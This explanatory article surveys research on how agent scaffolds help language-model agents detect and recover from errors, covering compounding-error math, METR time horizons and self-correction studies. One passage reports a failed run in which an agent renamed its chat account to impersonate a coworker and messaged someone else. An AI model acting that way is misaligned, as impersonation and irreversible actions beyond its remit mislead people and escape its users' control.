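# Error detection, recovery and self-verification in AI agent scaffolds: how much of agent performance they explain

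## What an agent scaffold is and what it might add

A language model takes in text, returns text and stops. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or check what effect its answer had. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it uses a tool, receives the result and acts again. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that makes this possible. It consists of the tools, prompts, loop, memory, any checks and the rules for stopping. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known scaffolds for programming.

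Changing the scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score on long tasks, even when the model stays the same. The reason is less clear. One explanation is that the scaffold supplies little new knowledge and mostly lets the model notice and repair its own mistakes, by running tests, reading error messages, backing up and trying again. Other explanations are that the scaffold helps because it brings in information or because it uses extra computation.

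The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used inconsistently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the instructions and tool descriptions (the scaffold) from the code that calls the model and carries out its tool calls (the harness), though it acknowledges that in many products "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense, which covers both parts, is more useful for explaining a score because a gain may come from either one.

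### A short run

Yao and colleagues gave the loop its usual form in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, chooses an action and receives an observation, which feeds the next thought. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a scaffold for personal assistants, attributes the agent's ability to correct itself to the observation, because an unexpected result can redirect the model's next step without outside help.

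Suppose a user reports that a Python library reads the price "1,200" as 1.2. The agent searches the code and finds the line that turns every comma into a decimal point. It changes the line to remove commas instead, tries "1,200" and gets 1200. Then it runs the library's test suite, and a test that used to pass now fails. For the input "3,50", the test expects 3.5 but the code returns 350. The agent infers that the library also accepts European prices, which use a comma as the decimal point. It revises the line to remove a comma only when exactly three digits follow it. All the tests pass, and the agent submits the fix.

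Without the loop, the agent's incorrect first edit would have been its final answer. A run's trajectory is the record of every action and its result.

### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between a model's score in a default set-up and its score after someone has worked to bring out what it can do. Evaluators call that work elicitation.

A scaffold has few ways to help with a knowledge question, such as which enzyme copies DNA, because the model answers in one step and gets no feedback on whether it was right. A scaffold could add a search engine, or ask the question ten times and take the most common answer, but the run has no intermediate result for the model to react to. By contrast, fixing the price bug took about eight steps, and a mistake at any of them could have ruined the patch. Anthropic makes the same distinction between single-turn and multi-turn evaluations in its guide, and warns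 that mistakes can "propagate and compound" over many turns.

How much a richer scaffold can add depends heavily on what counts as the default. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-4 under successively richer scaffolds on 195 tasks. The plainest scored 30%. The richest, which had more tools and a trained scorer that picked among eight proposed actions at every step, scored 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even the plainest scaffold let GPT-4 run commands and see their output, so the 30% already included any gain from seeing its own errors.

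A model can perform very differently under two scaffolds that both return command output. The Center for AI Safety tested OpenAI models on software-engineering tasks in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 37.4% under Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, and 52.1% under Codex. The full-size GPT-5.4 improved much less, from 50.5% to 54.7%. Error messages could reach the model under both scaffolds, so their presence alone cannot explain nano's 15-point gain, though nano may have made better use of them in Codex.

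### The benchmarks behind the scores

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code, and hidden tests check that its patch fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch passes. OpenAI, which created the set, explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it because it found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 often-failed problems, and signs that leading models had seen some solutions in training. An agent that remembers a fix doesn't need to recover from errors, so recovery may look less important here than it is on unfamiliar code.

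Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated environment, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark's reference scaffold, Terminus 2, is a simple loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal session and is the same for every model.

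*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. Each has one short answer, but reaching it takes browsing, file reading or calculation. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins at the time. An agent has no test suite to run before it submits an answer.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a shared testing system for many benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, some under more than one scaffold. The benchmarks include GAIA and *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 tasks.

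### What a scaffold can add

A scaffold can contribute to a score in at least five ways, and only some of them involve mistakes.

| What the scaffold adds | In the price run | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to act at all | Opening files, saving an edit | Neither; recovery and knowledge both depend on it |
| Information from outside | Reading the library's code | Knowledge |
| Error signals | The failing test | Recovery, if a successful repair follows |
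| More attempts | The second edit | Recovery, if the attempt responds to a detected error; otherwise extra draws |
| Better management of context | Keeping the issue text in view as the record grows | Mostly neither; it prevents errors |

The first row of the table, the ability to act, complicates any comparison with a bare model. A model that cannot save a file scores zero on every task that requires one, so the jump from zero to 40% with a scaffold combines the effects of being able to act and of everything else in the table. A useful baseline therefore has to be an agent already.

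Besides searching, many scaffolds bring in outside information by loading "skills", which Hugging Face's glossary defines as reusable packages of knowledge for multi-step tasks. A skill file that explained how the library treats commas would have prevented the first bad edit, so the agent would not have needed to recover from it.

The row for more attempts is the hardest to score from results alone. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget per task from one million to ten million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25%. A bigger budget lets an agent make repairs after failed tests, but it also lets the agent read more widely and finish tasks that are simply long. METR's scorer used its extra computation to choose among eight actions before the agent carried out any of them, so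 it could improve a run in which nothing went wrong.

Test output can belong to two rows at once. From the failure on "3,50", the agent learned both that it had made a mistake and that European prices are valid input. Two altered versions of the run would separate these effects. In one, the agent learns only that some test failed, without seeing the input or the expected value. In the other, the prompt mentions European prices from the start and the agent never sees a test result. If knowing that a test failed is enough for a repair, the model already had the information it needed and lacked only a signal to look again. If the sentence about European prices accounts for the whole improvement, the test helped by supplying that fact. Most published comparisons include or remove the whole message, so they can't separate the two effects.

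*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the benefits of post-training enhancements. It surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. It expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to perform as well without the enhancement. Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5.

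Davidson and colleagues based their main figure for agents on LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions using test results and the model's reflections on past failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Since they estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, they judged LATS to be worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute, at roughly 80 times the running cost. They took their data from other papers and ran no experiments. Because LATS combines search, feedback and reflection, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of error recovery. They gave no estimate for many other scaffolds because the model could not do the task without the scaffold.

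### Three claims in one

The idea that scaffolds work by error recovery contains three claims:

1. Recovery is the main mechanism. It contributes more than anything else a scaffold adds.
2. The share it explains is large, say half of the gain or more.
3. Most of the errors that agents repair were avoidable, meaning roughly that the same model with the same information would often have got the step right.

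Any of these claims can be false while another is true. Recovery could be the largest of five contributions but account for only 30% of the gain, which would make the first claim true and the second false. The third could be false even if recovery explained the whole gain. In the price run, the original line turned commas into decimal points, which suggests that somebody wanted decimal commas to work. We could start the model twenty times from that line. If it kept European prices working in twelve of the attempts, the bad edit was an avoidable slip that the test caught. If it never did, the test supplied information that the model could not have worked out without it, and "recovery" begins to look like a way of gathering knowledge.

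The natural way to measure how much of a scaffold's gain depends on one component is an ablation, an experiment that removes or restricts that component and holds the rest fixed. Suppose an agent scores 30% in a default set-up, 60% with a full scaffold, and 48% with the same scaffold when test results and error messages are withheld. The share of the gain that depends on those signals is then (60 − 48) / (60 − 30), or 40%. Shares measured this way need not add up to 100%, because components can overlap. If a test suite and a reviewer would each catch the same bugs, removing only one of them doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it a lot.

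Observing agents without changing their scaffolds gives weaker evidence of what a component adds than an experiment would. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks for signs of correction and checking. Runs in which the agent fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and runs in which it took explicit steps to verify its results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This pattern fits the explanation that recovery improves performance, but it would also appear if stronger models both checked more and solved more, or if easier tasks left more budget for checking. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in the leaderboard's results than models did, after allowing for cost and benchmark, but they add that the data are too coarse to show how much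 each component of a scaffold contributed.

Ablations can also be hard to interpret. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added modules one at a time to a plain Codex agent running GPT-5.4, instead of removing them, and tested each version on 125 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plain agent resolved 75.2% of tasks. The figure was 76.8% when the agent kept its working state in files, 74.4% with a separate verification stage, and 80.0% with a stricter rule for when to accept an attempt or try again. One task is 0.8 percentage points, so the first two changes amount to a net gain of two tasks and a net loss of one. The plain agent also already had a command line where it could run code. The experiment therefore measures what further structure adds to an agent that can already see its errors, which is a much narrower question than how much seeing them helps.

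For the third claim, the elicitation guidelines that METR (2024) published alongside its scaffold experiments provide a rough first way to sort agent failures. If an agent submits without checking its work, despite having plenty of budget left, METR calls the failure spurious, and a reminder in the scaffold might fix it. If an agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, the failure reflects a real limitation with no obvious remedy. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups. It also listed a case in which checking causes the failure, because the agent examines each step so carefully that it runs out of budget before finishing the task.

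## How errors build up over a long task and what recovery changes

The price bug took about eight steps to fix. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 92% chance of getting all eight right. Over 100 steps, its chance of getting everything right falls to 37%. Recovery could matter a great deal on long tasks, even if it does almost nothing for a single easy question.

### The basic model

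If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for the task length at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). For s = 50%, that length is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which would barely show on a short test, makes the task an agent can complete half the time ten times as long.

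To add recovery, let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong steps that the agent's checks flag, and r the repair rate, the share of flagged errors that it then corrects. A step ends up right if the agent gets it right at once, or gets it wrong, notices and fixes it. The probability of this is

p + (1 − p)dr

and the whole run succeeds with that probability raised to the power n. Only the product dr matters. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and fixes a third of them does as well as one that notices a third and fixes 90%.

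With p = 0.99, the chance of success is:

| Steps | No recovery | dr = 0.30 | dr = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 49.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.8% |

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, recovering from 30% of those errors raises its success rate by 0.3 points on a single step and by 13 points on a run of 100 steps. At 1,000 steps it adds almost nothing, because the average run still contains seven uncorrected errors. Weak recovery therefore helps most on medium-length tasks, while very long tasks need strong recovery or a lower error rate. For comparison, *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps in tests.

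Short questions gain little in this table because p is close to 1. If the agent had only a 50% chance of answering a single question correctly, a dr of 0.30 would add 15 points. But hard short questions usually give the agent no error signal, so d is low.

### When checking hurts

Checks also flag work that is correct. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct steps that the checks flag, and b the chance that the agent spoils a correct step after a false alarm. Step success is then p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr, and checking pays only if

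(1 − p)dr > pfb.

False alarms can lower an agent's success rate even when it fixes most of its errors. An agent with p = 0.99 might repair 60% of its errors, but wrongly flag 5% of its correct steps and ruin one in five of the steps it wrongly flags. In 10,000 steps, it would make 100 errors and repair 60, but it would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 correct steps and ruin 99 of them. Its success rate over 100 steps would fall from 37% to 25%.

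The condition is equivalent to p < dr / (dr + fb). In this example the right-hand side is 98.4%, so the same checks would help an agent that gets 95% of steps right and harm one that gets 99% right. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same fraction, in different notation, as the accuracy that repeated rounds of correction converge to on a given question, so an agent that starts above it gets worse with each round.

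Real models can fall on the wrong side of this line. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without tools or new evidence. Llama-3.1-70B initially got 89% of answers right on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) but made 159 of its 2,921 right answers wrong (5%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It made 19% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers had been right.

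In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, self-correction also lowered accuracy more on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%). Across five models, it worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 70% of the cases where a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the main cause was that it had wrongly identified an error.

In both experiments, the model could check its answers only by reviewing them itself. A test suite should raise fewer false alarms than self-review, which makes the condition easier for a coding agent to meet. But as models improve, p rises, and a check that once helped can start to do harm unless its false alarms also fall.

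### Unequal steps and clustered errors

The basic model assumes that every step has the same p. Suppose instead that an agent never makes a mistake on half of a benchmark's tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Average per-step accuracy is still 99%, but success over 100 steps is now 57% instead of 37%. Recovery also helps less. A dr of 0.30 adds 6 points instead of 13, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and fixing one often leaves another in the same run.

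Agents' results suggest large differences between tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyzes Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools from 32 applications, on which each model attempts each task three times. The outcome varied between attempts in only 22.5% of model-task pairs. In the rest, the model succeeded every time or failed every time, which would be unusual if each run were a series of independent, equally risky steps. Where outcomes varied, runs that drifted from a task's usual set of tools were more likely to fail.

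Errors also cluster within a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a finding from repeated Toolathlon runs that a tool call is 22.7 points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful null model but not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with some runs going well and others going badly wrong, and few reliable ways to predict which.

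The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, which is probably too optimistic. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants, the same misunderstanding can lead it to write the wrong code and then a test that the wrong code passes.

### Late discovery and lasting damage

In the basic model, the agent repairs an error before it takes the next step. In the price run, the test suite exposed the problem only after the agent had tried the bad edit, and the delay can be much longer. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a median gap of another 67% of the run. Since they studied only failures, their figures can't show how often agents recover.

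To allow for delay, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to a clean state, about 60% survive. A contaminated run then has a 5/6 chance of being repaired before it fails irreversibly, and this probability replaces dr. A slow agent can fail irreversibly even if it would eventually have found every error.

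Some actions immediately change things outside the agent, which leaves no time to catch the error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back or unsent the message. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

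### When past errors cause new ones

An agent reads the record of its own run before each step, so mistakes in that record could make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as errors.

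They first ran Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy per turn (p) were constant, it would have to be about 95% to produce that result. Instead, it fell as the runs went on.

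The decline could have come from the growing length of the record or from the errors in it. To tell which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, in larger models too. They call this effect self-conditioning. Harder problems can't explain the drop, because the researchers set the error rate.

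Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in its context. These models also don't receive their reasoning from previous turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Many current agents run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for the models that showed it.

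The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also do that because it has found nothing better to try.

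Asking the models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context (the limited amount of text a model can take in), and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Removing older turns from the context worked better. This is easy with a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but riskier when an agent needs information it read 50 steps earlier.

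Self-conditioning doesn't affect pⁿ, because a single error already makes the run fail. It matters once agents can recover, since a repaired error may stay in the record. Suppose the first error triples the error rate on all later steps, even if the agent repairs it. With p = 0.99 and dr = 0.30, success over 100 steps falls from 50% to 43%, which removes about half the benefit of recovery. With dr = 0.90, it falls from 90% to 85%.

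*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and attributes 83% of the effect to the surface form of the failed call in the record. But a record of a successful repair may help agents fix later errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to fix, which would explain part of that gap without any learning.

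### What lengthened METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known measurements of how agents fare as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and timed skilled people on most of them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

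Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and more skilful tool use. They base this on reading transcripts, and they also sorted a sample of failed runs by hand, assigning each to one category:

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (late 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
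| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Failures from repeating the same broken command fell from 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, the clearest sign of better recovery. An agent stuck in this way has usually seen an error message but failed to fix the problem. Early abandonment, however, doubled. This category includes agents that submitted a solution without checking it, which is a failure of self-verification. Together, the two categories cover 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, so errors that an agent might have caught or worked around remained common.

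These counts don't measure how much of the longer horizon came from recovery. They leave out successful runs, where recovery would have helped, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. The counts do suggest that much of the improvement in recovery came from the models, because Kwa and colleagues used the same basic scaffold for most of them. The exception was o1, which got a slightly different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment.

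Their tasks also gave agents many chances to recover. Very few penalized a single mistake, whereas a real deployment may include payments and messages that an agent can't take back.

### The half-life debate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's curves. This means that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

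This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the prediction is 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord thought the fit suggested that tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

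A constant hazard rate is compatible with both poor and excellent recovery, which weakens the second inference. If dr is the same throughout a run, recovery raises the success rate of every step but doesn't change the shape of the curve. An agent with p = 0.999 and no recovery has exactly the same curve as one with p = 0.99 that repairs 90% of its errors.

People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their failure rate had been constant, their success rate would have been close to zero by 12 hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the results combined people of different abilities.

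By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about the agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard rate to change over time. A shape parameter k below 1 means the rate falls as the task proceeds, and the estimates of k were around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a hazard that falls with task length even if the hazard is constant within every task, because only the easy tasks still have a good chance of success at great length. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early steps. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves METR publishes are compatible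 even with a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao gets around the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two 30-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 60-minute run. The chance that both succeed should then equal the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises, the task with that same chance of success is less than twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising hazard. The newer release is less clear, and its signs of a rising hazard disappear when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

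Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard. The hazard would also rise if a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao concludes that METR's data can't separate these explanations, and that an experiment to tell them apart would have to run the same task at several lengths.

A 2026 METR note by a main author on the time-horizon paper gives another reason not to read much into the shape of these curves. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR fits only two parameters per model, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and its agreement with Ord's prediction is weaker evidence. With its current tasks, METR can't fit horizons at 99% reliability, which Ord's first model put at about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. That would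 require about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, however well it recovered from its mistakes.

According to the note, the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months still holds. The note also does not change the failure counts, because those came from reading transcripts rather than from a fitted curve.

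## How an agent can tell that it has made a mistake

An agent can repair a mistake only after it gets an error signal, which is any evidence that something is wrong, such as a crash, a failed test, or a doubt that arises when the agent rereads its plan. These signals differ in how much they depend on the model that made the mistake. A compiler applies the same rules whatever the agent believes, but an agent that rereads its own reasoning checks it using the same beliefs that produced it.

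| Source of the signal | What it catches | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and tool errors | Broken syntax, missing files, crashes | Code that runs but does the wrong thing | A meaningless call may still succeed |
| Existing tests | Departures from behavior that somebody has already specified | Behavior that no test covers | A test may be faulty, or may demand old behavior that the user wants changed |
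| Tests the agent writes | Code that doesn't do what the agent intended | Mistakes in the intention | A pass can make a wrong solution look confirmed |
| Inspection of the result | Visible faults, such as an empty file or an absurd price | Wrong results that look plausible | The agent may misread what it sees |
| Rereading its own reasoning | Slips in arithmetic or logic | False assumptions that the agent still holds | A right answer may start to look wrong |
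| Review by another model | Things the first model overlooked | Errors that both models would make | The reviewer may approve or object without really checking |

Review by another model is the hardest to place in this order, because its independence depends on which model does the review and what information it receives.

### Tool errors and existing tests

Error messages from tools are easy to get and usually reliable, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a step worked. The bad edit to the price library ran without error, and only the test suite exposed it. In some of the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success.

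Existing tests are more informative because someone other than the agent decided what the right output was. But a failed test doesn't always show why the code is wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They gave models short Python problems along with the full set of grading tests, so every failure was caught. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version.

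Repairing programs can be compared with spending the same number of attempts on fresh ones, since the tests would identify a correct program either way. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each of 300 programming challenges and repaired each program once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs.

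GPT-4 repaired more of its failed programs when it had better explanations of the faults. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 of these programs, and GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with their explanations and 33.3% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. GPT-4 is an old model and the figures will have changed, but an agent still has to find out why a test failed before it can fix the fault.

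### Tests that share the agent's misunderstanding

Suppose the price library had come without tests. The agent believes that commas always separate thousands, so its edit removes every comma. It then writes three tests based on the same belief:

| Input | Value the agent expects | Value the code returns | Value the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,200" | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| "12,500" | 12500 | 12500 | 12500 |
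| "3,50" | 350 | 350 | 3.5 |

All three tests pass. The third includes the input that should expose the bug, but the agent worked out the expected value from the same false belief that it wrote into the code.

An agent's own tests compare the code with what the agent meant it to do, so they catch slips in carrying out a plan. For example, if the agent meant to remove every comma from a price but its edit removed only the first, a test with "1,200,000" would fail. To catch a mistake in the plan itself, like reading "3,50" as 350, the agent needs expected values from somewhere else, such as the issue text, the documentation or a file of real prices. Writing a test might also make the agent question that reading, but nothing forces it to.

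An agent's tests catch slips more often than misunderstandings, so the detection rate falls as the agent keeps testing. If an agent made 100 errors of each kind, and its tests caught 90% of the slips and 5% of the misunderstandings, the first batch of tests would catch 95 of the 200 errors, or 47.5%. Once the agent fixed those, 10 slips and 95 misunderstandings would remain. A second batch with the same catch rates for each kind would find only about 13% of them. An incorrect patch can therefore pass every test that the agent wrote.

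Inspecting the result gives the agent evidence that it didn't make up. If the agent ran its edited code on a shop's catalogue, it might see a cup of coffee priced at 350, but it would have to notice the price and interpret it correctly. Wang and colleagues traced the original fault in 10 of 95 failed runs to an agent that misread or dropped something it had observed.

### Rereading without new evidence

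When a model only rereads its answer, any improvement has to come from its own judgment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, then asked it to answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision.

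Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers, known as oracle labels, to decide when to stop. They sent only wrong answers back for revision. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the labels:

| Model and test | First answer | After revision with labels | After two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
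| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (factual questions) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The labels flagged every wrong answer and no correct ones. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, that alone could produce most of GPT-3.5's gain. If a model guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, it would fix a quarter of its wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-4 would reach 91% the same way, more than the 85.5% it actually scored.

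Without labels, accuracy fell in all six cases. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look useful. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for all the concepts, the first attempt included 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

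Questioning a model's answers can make it less accurate. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models with phrases such as the one in the title. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The challenge contained no evidence about the answer, so it was a false alarm whenever the answer was right. GPT-4 could partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, changing 30% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the right ones. But 88% of its initial answers were right, so it abandoned about nine right answers for every four wrong ones.

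### The 2024 reply

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) attributes the earlier failures to the instruction to "find problems", which suggests that the answer is wrong, and to a temperature above zero, which adds randomness to the output. GPT-4's average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with that instruction, but rose slightly, to 89.7%, with neutral wording and zero temperature. The paper's four main models gained an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points.

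Wording clearly matters, but temperature can't explain all of the earlier losses, because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 both lost accuracy even when Huang and colleagues ran them at zero temperature. Liu and colleagues also report a much larger gain for Qwen 2.5 14B, from 73.7% to 85.4% on average. That model's first answers were worse than the 3B version's, which suggests that something in the set-up had lowered its initial performance.

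Later evidence doesn't support the idea that models can always correct their own mistakes. Zhang tried five revision instructions with 11 models on BoolQ's yes/no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral instruction lowered it least. In the wider study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

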